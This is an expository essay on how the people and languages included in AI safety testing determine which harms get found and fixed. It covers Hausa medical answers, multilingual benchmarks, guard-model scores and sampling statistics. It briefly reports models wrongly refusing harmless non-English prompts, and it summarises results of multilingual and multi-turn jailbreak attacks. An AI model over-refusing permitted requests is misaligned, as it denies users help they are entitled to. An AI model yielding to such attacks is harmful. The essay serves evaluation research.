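# How the choice of measured populations shapes which AI harms get fixed

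## How a failure becomes a fix, and where people are selected

Companies that build AI systems correct harmful behaviour once somebody has found it. They look for it by testing a model on prepared questions, paying people to grade its answers, hiring others to attack it, and collecting complaints after its public release. Each method relies on particular people. Somebody wrote the questions in a certain language and with certain situations in mind, and somebody else decided which answers were acceptable and which were dangerous. The people whose language, traits, judgments or complaints enter a measurement of a system's failures are its *measured population*.

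The *deployed population* is everyone the system affects in use, including people who never use it themselves. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software that child welfare agencies use to help decide placements, where a caseworker may read the output but the decision affects a foster child. The *coverage gap* is the part of the deployed population, or of its harms, that a measurement leaves out. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that these gaps follow a pattern, because teams in a handful of countries write the standard safety tests in English, with their own laws and institutions in mind.

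If developers can repair only the problems they know about, the coverage gap should determine whose problems they repair. This empirical claim is plausible, but it could be wrong in several ways.

### From a wrong answer to a corrected model

In an invented case, a man in the Nigerian city of Kano has taken tuberculosis drugs for two months and feels well again. His daughter asks a chatbot in Hausa, a language with tens of millions of speakers across northern Nigeria and the Sahel, whether he can stop. The chatbot replies in fluent Hausa that he can, although the standard course lasts six months. Stopping early is a main cause of resistance to rifampicin, one of the drugs in the course, so neighbours who have never used the chatbot may catch a resistant infection from him.

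The family is invented, but its question comes from *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on twelve medical questions in matching English and Hausa versions. Two fluent Hausa speakers scored the 128 answers against Nigerian treatment guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for an actively harmful one. The five models small enough to run offline on an ordinary computer averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa.

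A failure can be fixed only after someone notices it. The daughter is badly placed to notice because she asked about something she did not know. Oladimeji and colleagues make the general point that the users least able to catch a fluent wrong answer are the most likely to ask. A nurse might notice when asking why the man no longer collects his tablets. A tester might have caught the error before release by typing the question in Hausa. The developer's staff might find it in real conversations. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, which are models that scan live traffic for breaches of the company's usage policy. But the daughter's question breaches no policy, and no developer can scan the traffic of a model that runs offline on someone's laptop.

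Then a *rater*, a person who judges whether an output is harmful or acceptable, has to call this one harmful. In the Kano case that person must read Hausa and know the six-month rule. Even then the judgment can be hard. The two raters in the Hausa study agreed well on whether answers were correct (Cohen's kappa 0.70, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). Kappa was only 0.22 on whether answers were *harmful*, although the raters gave the same label to 82.8% of them, because kappa drops when one label is rare. Nearly all of the 22 disputes concerned garbled or evasive replies to medical emergencies. One rater looked for harm in what the reply said, while the other considered what would happen to a person who needed urgent advice and did not get it. The researchers settled the disputes with an explicit rule, which alone lowered the share of the small models' Hausa answers that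 counted as harmful from 38% to 25%.

Some researchers use another model instead of a person to rate answers. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes prompting Google's Gemini to grade Hausa answers against a written rubric, with local guidelines for sensitive topics. The human judgment then comes from whoever writes the rubric.

Somebody also has to record the failure, either in the company's own files or in an *incident database*, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms that its editors build mostly from news reports. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, a system that helped cause it, and actual harm or a near miss. This normally excludes wrong answers that no one relied on and errors that occur only in testing. The harmful answers in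 the Hausa study would therefore not qualify, because they were all replies to made-up patients. The Kano case would qualify only if the man stopped his treatment, someone connected that to the chatbot, and the connection reached a public source. A reporting system can shorten this process. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers systems that take reports directly from users and victims, as well as from companies.

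Next, the developer's staff rank the failure against others. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that, within severe mental illness, the company started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. The clinicians it consulted endorsed the choice. To rank the Kano failure at all, staff would need some idea of how many Hausa speakers ask about tuberculosis, and someone in the discussion would need to know why two months is a bad time to stop treatment.

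Developers usually correct a model in *post-training*, which follows its initial learning from text and uses human or automated feedback to shape its behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as the usual techniques. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI with its mental-health work, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the safety of the model's answers. Anthropic also mentions updating the reward model, which scores answers during training, and editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before each conversation. To correct the tuberculosis answer, someone has to write or approve a good answer in Hausa, or the company has to rely on a correction in English carrying over. The copy on a laptop stays uncorrected until its owner downloads a new one.

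Finally, the developer repeats the test, often using a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test inputs with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. OpenAI reported that, on more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, its automated grading found the new version of GPT-5 92% compliant with the behaviour it wanted, compared with 27% for the previous version. Developers publish many such results in a *system card*, which describes a model's tests and safeguards at release. If the repeat test is in English, the published score can rise even if the Hausa answer is unchanged.

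### Four selections of people

Four groups of people influenced what happened, or failed to happen, after the Kano conversation, and arguments about "representative" testing tend to treat them as one group. Test writers choose the people whose inputs are included in tests. Developers choose the raters and the people who do the *red teaming*, which means deliberately probing a model for harmful outputs before or after release. Whose complaints get recorded depends on the habits of newspapers, regulators and complaint desks.

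Benchmarks and red teaming are both called safety evaluation, but a benchmark keeps its inputs fixed, while a red team keeps changing them until the model fails. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that red teaming is adversarial and does not represent a population, so a team that makes a model fail on a third of its attempts has not shown that a third of anyone's conversations go wrong. A red team's findings depend on what its members think to try. Gaikwad's main argument against replacing human red teams with automated ones follows from this: software can search a given list of harms faster and more cheaply than people can, but it cannot tell when a harm is missing from the list.

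A developer can do well on one of these selections and badly on another. Gaikwad tested an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same harmful requests in English and five other languages, including Yoruba and Bengali. The inputs were broad, but software translated the prompts and a small classifier graded the replies. One of the more striking figures, a 24% unsafe rate on one set of Yoruba prompts, is based on six replies that no Yoruba speaker had checked. OpenAI chose its judges widely, drawing clinicians from a network whose members have practised in 60 countries, but its announcement does not break the results down by language or country, so a reader cannot tell how wide the choice of conversations was. For the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor ask editors to search local outlets and non-English terms, and to describe each harm in its own institutional setting. They still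 expect wealthy countries and English-language reporting to be over-represented, because editors can only record what has been published.

So "representative" means little unless it is clear which selection it describes. For example, raters from sixty countries will not find the tuberculosis error if nobody gives them a Hausa answer to rate.

### Three kinds of harm

Researchers also measure different kinds of harm with different instruments, so a group can be well covered for one kind of harm and missing for another.

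Unequal performance is the easiest to measure, because a tester can set the same task for each group and compare the scores. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) uses the term capability fairness for the standard that a model should perform equally well across groups unless there is good reason for a difference. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of a business owner who asks whether the firm can sue a competitor for defamation. In English, the model began to explain what defamation is and what a claimant has to establish. In Hausa, it opened by saying that professional advisers could help. The Hausa answer doesn't obviously injure anyone, but it is a worse service than the English one.

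Stereotyping is a form of representational harm. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), following earlier work, describes such harm as showing some social groups in a less favourable light, demeaning them or failing to recognise that they exist. Researchers have no set of correct answers to test against, so they count offensive completions or compute how strongly a model associates a group's name with particular traits, and they still argue about what should count. A model can also harm people other than the person typing. If it demeans Hausa people in response to English input, an English test could catch this, provided the raters recognise the insult.

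Physical or psychological injury is the hardest harm to measure, because it happens to a person after the conversation is over. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers, nearly all published before late 2023. Of these measures, 6.7% dealt with gaps in quality of service, 13.1% with representational harm, and 29.2% with a category that combined diminished well-being, privacy violations and loss of agency. They found no case where anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as the model or its output, to a harm that users later experienced. The measures were mostly of hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm. The scores in the Hausa study also measure a hazard, since the model's advice would hurt someone who followed it, but no patient did. For injuries that did occur, the main public evidence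 is incident reporting, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts injury or harm to health first in its list of harms.

Much multilingual safety testing checks whether a model refuses harmful requests as reliably in one language as in another. In the medical case, the daughter's request was harmless and she needed an answer. As Oladimeji and colleagues point out, a test of refusals does not distinguish a correct answer from a confident wrong one, so a developer could add Hausa to such a test and still miss this failure.

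### The causal claim, and how it could fail

The claim to test is that measuring a group leads developers to fix failures that affect it. This implies that if someone had tested the tuberculosis question in Hausa, the developer would have corrected the answer, or corrected it sooner. Better service for well-measured groups would not be enough to prove the claim, because a company may test in the languages of customers it already plans to serve. The same business decision would then lead to both the testing and the fixes.

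Fixes might carry over to groups nobody measured. The sixth model in the Hausa study was a frontier model, one of the most capable available. It scored 2.00 in English and 1.75 in Hausa, with no harmful answers in either. Oladimeji and colleagues describe Hausa as effectively absent from safety evaluation, so the model seems to have become competent in Hausa without targeted measurement. The evidence is thin, though. Twelve questions in two languages for six models would make 144 answers, but the researchers had 128 after dropping frontier calls that returned errors. Their published averages are consistent with the frontier model being scored on four questions per language, all about tuberculosis. Its developer may also have trained it on Hausa medical text or tested it in Hausa privately, which could explain the good score. Any carry-over also seems to depend on the model, since the two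 small models with extra medical training did respectably in English but lost that advantage in Hausa.

Developers might also measure a harm and not fix it. Gaikwad cites the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated the devices mostly on light-skinned people. Researchers documented the resulting error in 2005, but it was still unfixed in 2020, when another team reported that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Audits of facial analysis software can help show whether AI developers fix harms once they are measured.

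Or the missing groups might suffer no distinct harms. If Hausa speakers met the same failures as everyone else at the same rates, English tests would find those failures, and leaving out Hausa would miss little. Gaikwad says this result would count against the coverage argument, and the six-language experiment was a first attempt to look for it. Llama gave no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts, but it gave 35 (9.3%) to 375 prompts in the other five languages. The 375 prompts are translations of the same 75 requests, so they are not fully independent, but each of the five languages produced at least five unsafe replies. When asked for copyrighted song lyrics, however, Llama reproduced them in English but not in Yoruba, because it does not write Yoruba well enough. Gaikwad left those prompts out of the reported rates because they measured ability rather than safety.

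## Which people and languages safety test sets cover

Gaikwad took the harmful requests for the six-language experiment from HarmBench, a public test set in English, so the requests in all six languages reflected what HarmBench's creators considered harmful. Builders of a safety test set must decide which harms to list, who writes the prompts and in which languages, which groups the prompts mention, and who or what scores the replies. Each decision leaves some people out, often for reasons that have little to do with safety.

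### How a test set gets its contents

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set in ten African languages and English. Its ten categories of harm come from an existing benchmark, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the work of two experts on AI governance in Africa. A language model, Grok 3, wrote short scenarios set in each country, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario. Three native speakers per country judged whether the scenarios were realistic and labelled the requests as safe or unsafe. Reviewers corrected machine translations of the English text into the local language. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored the tested models' replies.

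This procedure is careful, but it still excludes people at almost every step. The team chose languages partly by how much text they have online and whether qualified annotators were available, so languages with little online text or few annotators were unlikely to be included. The team classifies nine of the ten languages as belonging to mainly English-speaking settings, and only Wolof represents French-speaking Africa. The team settled on Grok 3 partly because some of the models it tried first would not write scenarios about sensitive subjects. If it had kept using one of those models, the test set would have left out those subjects even though no one had decided to exclude them.

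The list of harms limits a safety test most, because nobody writes prompts for a harm that isn't on it. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only risks defined in advance. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out.

### Most public tests are in English

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 144 public datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published from June 2018 to December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) are in English only. Ten are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. The remaining 16 combine English with at least one other language. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its test cases were automatically translated from English. The other 143 datasets together cover 31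 languages.

Dataset authors also come from a narrow range of places. Of the 20 organisations that contributed to the most datasets, 16 are American. About half of the datasets are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, so the tests often reflect those researchers' own language and surroundings.

Röttger and colleagues gathered their list partly by asking safety researchers on Twitter and Reddit, and they included only datasets that anyone can download. They may have missed work that circulates elsewhere, and they could not count companies' private tests. Their count is also two years old, and several African-language sets have appeared since. But Mustafa and Wu, who reviewed 37 benchmarks relevant to multilingual safety from 2019 to 2026, still describe the field's tests as largely designed for English-dominant settings.

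### Three languages, one at a time

A dataset that lists Hausa among its languages may contain very little usable Hausa. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 21 resources, examining each one's Hausa, Swahili or French portion separately. One resource only re-tested an existing set, which left 20 datasets with 25 single-language portions.

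The available data often covered less than advertised. The paper for the TukaBench benchmark describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release contained 300. The page for NaijaOffens, a collection of offensive posts, advertises 17,150 annotated tweets, but the folder that should contain them does not exist. One Swahili resource offers 101,014 labelled items, but they come from three older collections, parts of which also appear in other datasets in the audit. A developer who tests a model on two of these overlapping datasets may be using some of the same tweets twice.

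Onuoha and colleagues also recorded which harms each language's tests cover. They separated native material, which people wrote in the language, from translated material. "Adapted" in the table means that native speakers adjusted a translation to local culture.

| Harm | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
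| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Synthetic or translated only | Native | Translated only |

Hausa clearly has the worst coverage, but Swahili has native material for as many categories as French. Researchers built a collection around an election, so Swahili has native misinformation tests, which French lacks. Coverage seems to depend on what a research community needed at the time as well as on how much text a language has online.

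The most worrying entry is self-harm in Hausa, because people often talk about suicide indirectly, and a translated English prompt may not resemble anything a Hausa speaker would type. *AfriGuard*, which was not in the audit, may have started to fill this gap, because Azime and colleagues warned their annotators to expect self-harm content, although their Hausa prompts began as English ones. Only one person assessed each portion of the audit, and it probably missed some datasets because its authors relied on citations and searches to find them.

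Even a good test can give a misleading impression of coverage. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Swahili material to an international exercise that tested whether AI agents commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Onuoha and colleagues consider the exercise serious work, but it covers none of the six harms in the table. Someone who heard that a national institute had tested AI in Swahili could easily assume that those harms were covered.

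### Which groups bias tests name

Tests for social bias usually work from a list of groups. One such test, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence templates with around 600 descriptions of people to produce about 460,000 test cases. A group without a description gets none of those cases. Early lists leaned heavily towards gender. Röttger and colleagues found that 14 of the 25 safety datasets from 2018 to 2021 were about social bias, and 13 of those 14 covered gender, alone or alongside categories such as race, religion and sexual orientation.

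BBQ was the bias test that developers used most in the same review, with results in 6 of the 29 release publications that Röttger and colleagues examined for leading models in mid-2024. It gives a model a short story about two people and asks a question that the story may not answer, to see whether the model relies on a stereotype. Its nine main categories are age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race or ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status and sexual orientation, so caste is not among them. BOLD, an older test of text completion, covers profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology, but omits caste and disability.

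BBQ is designed for English-speaking American settings, where leaving out caste is understandable. The omission matters when a company uses BBQ results as evidence about a product it also sells in India. Someone writing a test for caste bias has to know which surnames, occupations and diets Indian readers may infer caste from, so adding a word to a template isn't enough.

A test set can include disabled people as subjects without testing how a model treats disabled users. BBQ's prompts only describe disabled people to the model, so they can reveal that it assumes a disabled job applicant is less competent, but not that it gives a blind user instructions that depend on seeing the screen.

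### Do the gaps hide failures?

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews early studies of multilingual attacks, which found that safeguards were much weaker in languages with little text online than in English. Newer studies mostly find a gap too, but its size varies enormously between models.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that 155 doctors, teachers, religious leaders, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written for an earlier project led by Google. One question concerns a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from the health risks. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how an assistant should behave in the relevant country. Two other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google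 Translate put everything into ten African languages.

Abdullahi and colleagues then tested how well fifteen models could detect whether the assistant in each conversation had broken the rules. Eight were guardian models, which developers add to a chatbot to filter harmful content. The test used the F1 score, which is 100 for a perfect result and falls with both missed violations and false alarms. When the rules and the conversation were both in an African language, DeepSeek-3.1 scored highest, at 80.6, down from 98.4 in English. Llama Guard 3, a guardian model from Meta, fell from 50.2 to 37.6. PolyGuard, a multilingual guardian model, rose slightly, from 58.3 to 60.9.

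The English versions were about the same African subjects, and all seven general-purpose models scored above 94 on them, so most of the drop must come from the languages, including translation errors, rather than from unfamiliar subject matter. An English test about Nigerian smokers would not have shown this drop. But *UbuntuGuard* measures whether a model recognises a bad answer, and a model can fail at that without giving bad answers itself.

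Onuoha and colleagues use *UbuntuGuard* as their clearest example of unequal quality. Its Hausa rules averaged 66.4 on an automatic measure of translation quality, below the cut-off of 70 that Abdullahi and colleagues had set, while its Swahili rules averaged 93.3. However, Abdullahi and colleagues removed every test pair in which the rules or the conversation missed the cut-off, though this shrank the Hausa test from 468 pairs to 278 and the Igbo test from 388 to 98. They did not score the training data, so weak Hausa may remain there.

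Gaikwad's small experiment did examine a model's own answers, those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All 35 unsafe answers were to prompts in languages other than English. The model gave 24 of them to the 125 prompts that included background text with the request, and 11 to the 250 plain requests. A test with only plain requests would have shown a much smaller gap between English and the other languages.

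The machine translation may not have mattered much. When Gaikwad kept only prompts on which two translation systems roughly agreed, no language's rate moved by more than 2.4 percentage points. The judge is a bigger concern because it was a smaller version of the Llama Guard that did badly in *UbuntuGuard*, and Gaikwad had no check on its errors. The samples are also small enough that the true English rate on prompts with background text could be as high as 13%.

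A larger test of the same model supports Gaikwad's general finding. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) used 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. The model gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the prompts in English and 0.65% in German, but to 13% in Czech, 34% in Slovenian and 35% in Latvian. Slovenian and Latvian are official languages of the European Union, so the problem is not limited to poorer countries. Most of the gap disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter version, which gave unsafe answers to 3.3% of the prompts in English and 5.6% in Latvian. Seven of the other languages had lower rates than English.

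Azime and colleagues found a similar contrast in African languages. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 98.8 out of 100 for safety in English and 96.7 in the African languages, while Llama 3.1 8B fell from 76.0 to 32.2. The judge model comes from the same family as GPT-5.6 Luna, which may have raised that model's scores, but Gemini 3.6 Flash also lost only about five points. These results fit the Hausa medical study, in which the frontier model did well and the small ones did not. People who rely on small models, because these are free or run offline, probably face most of the risk.

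Other recent results fall between these extremes. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in languages with plenty of online text and 43.9% in those with little, although the researchers could still detect from the models' internal activity that the requests were harmful. In *LSR* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English and 40% in Hausa. That result deserves little weight, because the test has only 14 prompts per language, all from a single author, and no other native speaker reviewed them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human annotators, found that safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker outside English, though this varied by type of harm.

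Counting refusals can also hide a failure. One of the two open models in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) refused harmful prompts about equally often in all the languages tested, but it wrongly refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the 11 other languages. A test that contained only harmful prompts would have missed this difference. Azime and colleagues found that small models often didn't help with harmful requests because their replies were garbled. A simple scoring rule would count that as safe behaviour, even though the same model would be just as useless to someone with a legitimate question.

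### Some models fail more often in English

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent 315 harmful requests in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models, ten times each. Twenty-two of the configurations had their highest rate of unsafe replies in English, although the researchers had expected the worst results in languages with little online text.

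A configuration is a model with particular settings for how random its replies are. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, so the 22 don't represent a third of all models. They are all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek, and two of the five from Claude. Grok's unsafe rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's was only about 3% overall, so its reversal involves few replies. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the older studies.

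Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in Bengali only because it had not understood the request. They found signs of incomprehension in 2.2% of replies, too few to explain the difference. When they repeated the experiment with another set of prompts, 22 of 53 configurations again did worst in English, but this group included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok. Even the direction of the gap can therefore depend on which prompts a tester uses.

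Zhang and colleagues' other main finding is that configurations that refused one type of harmful request more often generally refused the others more often too. They take this as evidence that refusals depend mainly on one shared mechanism. In their statistical analysis, the strongest common factor was about seven times as large as the next one, but with the second set of prompts it was only 3.3 times as large, barely above their threshold of 3. If they are right, leaving a harm category out of a test set is less dangerous than it looks, since a model that refuses to help with fraud will probably refuse to help with theft.

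A mechanism shared across harms can still protect users less well in some languages than in others. After accounting for each model's overall safety and each language's overall difficulty, Zhang and colleagues looked for requests that were still harder to handle safely than in English. These made up 44% of the requests they compared in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, against 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The largest gaps were more common for physical crimes, such as theft and weapons offences, than for abstract harms such as discrimination.

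So languages with little online text are not always less safe. This study cannot settle whether *untested* languages are less safe, because its main set of prompts had been public since 2023 and included Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Developers could already have used it to find and fix failures in those languages. The results do show that an English score is a poor guide to safety in other languages. A developer who has only that score cannot tell whether a model is safer or much less safe in Javanese.

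Some evidence suggests that developers fix what is easy to test. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Marx and Dunaiski, which found that single harmful prompts in African languages now rarely succeed, while attacks spread over several messages still succeed 42% to 71% of the time. Nearly all the native Hausa and Swahili test material consists of single prompts or posts. But Onuoha and colleagues note that the longer attacks work about as well in English, where test data is plentiful, so a shortage of African-language data cannot be the whole explanation.

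### Translating a test and writing one

Translation can change a prompt's meaning. Native speakers who helped Zhang and colleagues rated 945 translated prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11% of them. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car", a harmless request that doesn't test safety. These errors spoiled individual prompts, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in which prompts were unusually hard in a given language.

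A well-translated prompt can still be a poor test if it doesn't fit the local culture. The native speakers reviewed 30 prompts that were well translated but produced very different results from the English originals, and found some cultural mismatch in 12 of them. Some prompts mentioned the FBI or American social security numbers, which mean little to most people in Thailand. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues treat cultural mismatch only as a plausible cause of the different results.

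A more basic limit of translated test sets is that they contain only questions somebody thought to ask in English. Lemofouet and colleagues describe an open model that, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. To write a prompt that catches this, someone has to know the products and what people use them for.

Writing prompts locally makes results hard to compare across languages. If a model scores worse on Hausa prompts than on a different set of English ones, the Hausa prompts may simply be harder. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues call for more natively written tests that are also comparable across languages. They know of no existing dataset that is both.

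Azime et al. and Abdullahi et al. compromise by creating local content in English and then translating it. This produces matching versions of each prompt and covers subjects an American author might never think of, but it is less likely to capture how people actually write. Gaikwad points out that translation tends to lose slang, euphemisms and the mixing of languages within a sentence, all of which can carry the harmful meaning. Only four of the 25 portions in the audit include mixed-language text, and none includes Ajami, the Arabic-based script that some Hausa speakers use.

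## How sample size and weighting change what a test shows

Even when a test includes a group, it may have too few of that group's prompts to reveal a failure, or the group may barely affect the final score. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has three groups of users, and every user uses it equally often. Its developer tests it on 1,000 prompts, divided among the groups in proportion to their share of users.

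| Group | Share of users | True failure rate | Prompts in the test | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9 |
| B | 8% | 4% | 80 | 3.2 |
| C | 2% | 10% | 20 | 2 |

The overall failure rate is the average of the three rates, weighted by share of users: (0.90 × 1%) + (0.08 × 4%) + (0.02 × 10%) = 1.42%. This is close to A's rate and does not show that failures are ten times as common in C as in A.

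Changes in C's failure rate also barely affect the overall rate. If C's failure rate doubled to 20%, the overall rate would rise only to 1.62%. The developer probably wouldn't notice the increase, because chance typically moves the result of a 1,000-prompt test by about 0.37 percentage points. Fixing every failure in C would lower the overall rate to 1.22%, but cutting A's rate by a quarter would lower it slightly more.

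The usual remedy is *disaggregated evaluation*, which means reporting results separately for each group instead of as one average. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives detailed guidance on it, and includes an example in which a system is right about all 90 people in one group and wrong about all 10 in another, yet has an overall accuracy of 90%. The paper also cites an observation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that readers tend to overlook differences between numbers close to 100%. Success rates of 99% and 90% look fairly similar, but the equivalent failure rates of 1% and 10% make the tenfold difference obvious.

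### What twenty prompts can reveal

Separate reporting doesn't help much if a group has only a few prompts. If a model fails on a share *r* of a group's prompts, the chance that *n* independent prompts produce no failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With 20 prompts and a 10% failure rate, C would get a perfect score in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of tests, despite having the highest failure rate of any group. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the developer needs 29 prompts from C, or 299 from a group with a 1% failure rate.

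Suppose the test has found no failures in C. If C's true failure rate were 14%, a test of 20 prompts would still find none about one time in 20, so by the usual 95% standard the developer cannot rule out a rate near 14%. Drug-safety researchers use a shortcut called the rule of three: if none of *n* patients has a side effect, the upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age or gender. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects. The same question applies to AI tests, because a judge model that cannot recognise harmful Hausa replies will also report zero failures.

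Gaikwad found no unsafe replies to 75 English prompts, but by this rule the true rate could be as high as 4%. If the frontier model's record of no harmful answers in the Hausa medical study is based on only four questions, its true rate could be just over 50%.

The error bars that evaluators usually publish can hide this uncertainty. The standard formula for the error of a measured rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is zero when a test finds no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the interval then has zero width, even though 20 prompts can't prove a model perfect. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which run up to about 16% for zero failures in 20. (The limit is higher than 14% because these intervals leave 2.5% on each side instead of 5% on one.) The problem isn't limited to perfect scores. In the paper's simulations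 with 100 questions, the standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

A developer also has to decide what the 20 prompts represent. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a test from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Zero failures in 20 may accurately describe the model's performance on the test, but C's members will ask questions from that wider universe. Running the same 20 prompts five times produces 100 replies and shows how consistent the model is, but it adds no new situations. Twenty prompts built from one template have a similar weakness, because the model tends to pass or fail them together. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the usual correction for related questions gave unreliable confidence intervals in small tests.

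Showing that C fares worse than A takes more prompts than finding a single failure. A textbook approximation for two groups of equal size is

*n* = 7.85 × [*r*₁(1 − *r*₁) + *r*₂(1 − *r*₂)] ÷ (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

where *n* is the number of prompts per group and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two failure rates. The constant 7.85 allows a 5% risk of a false alarm and gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 1% and 10%, the answer is 97, or about 100 prompts per group. Telling 4% from 1% takes about 420. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using this type of calculation, called power analysis, to choose the number of test items. A developer who draws prompts by user share would need a test of 5,000 to get 100 from C.

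### Drawing more prompts from small groups

*Stratified sampling* needs far fewer prompts. The developer fixes in advance how many prompts to draw from each group, for example 800 from A and 100 each from B and C. The expected failures are then 8, 4 and 10, which gives a raw failure rate of 2.2%. This overstates the problem because C supplies 10% of the prompts but only 2% of the users. The developer corrects this by reweighting, which means multiplying each group's measured rate by its share of users and adding the results. This gives 1.42% again.

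In this example, taking 100 prompts away from A makes the overall figure slightly more precise. Its typical error falls from 0.37 points to 0.36, because B and C have higher failure rates and their results vary more from prompt to prompt. So the developer can learn much more about C without a larger test or a worse overall estimate, although an equal split between the three groups would raise the error to 0.50 points. The main difficulty is finding people who can write and grade 100 realistic prompts for C.

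Barocas and colleagues say that a test meant to give conclusive evidence about future users needs a roughly balanced dataset, with enough data on each group. Existing datasets often don't meet this requirement. Women with darker skin made up 7.4% of the images in one standard face dataset they cite and 4.4% in another.

Reweighting works only if the developer knows how likely each case was to enter the sample. Developers rarely know this for conversations that reach reviewers through complaints, as Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) explain in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They tested what happens when a skewed sample is treated as random, using 68,371 chatbot responses that users had already rated for satisfaction. They drew samples in which responses that users had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed them without correcting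 for this. The estimates were biased, and larger samples did not reduce the bias. Larger samples did narrow the 95% intervals around the wrong value, so the intervals contained the true value far less often than they should.

A developer can use another kind of reweighting to investigate why groups differ. Suppose the chatbot fails on 20% of questions about drug doses and on nothing else. If these questions make up 5% of A's conversations, 20% of B's and 50% of C's, the failure rates will be 1%, 4% and 10%, even though the chatbot answers the same question equally well for everyone. If the developer reweights the results so that each group has the same mix of questions, the gap disappears.

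Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, recommend such weighted comparisons alongside ordinary group results. Their paper is about models that predict outcomes such as illness. They argue that even when such a model predicts as well as possible for every group, its average scores will usually differ across groups because the groups' circumstances differ. The original result still matters after the adjustment, because C's members still meet a failure in one conversation out of ten. The developer learns from the adjustment only that dosage questions need work.

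### Which group comes first

Suppose the developer now knows all three failure rates and has to choose which group's failures to fix first. In 10,000 conversations there are 90 failures in A, 32 in B and 20 in C. The developer would start with A if it ranked the groups by number of failures, but with C if it ranked them by failure rate. If C's failures are five times as severe as the others, C also ranks first by total harm, because its 20 failures are equivalent to 100 in A, which has only 90.

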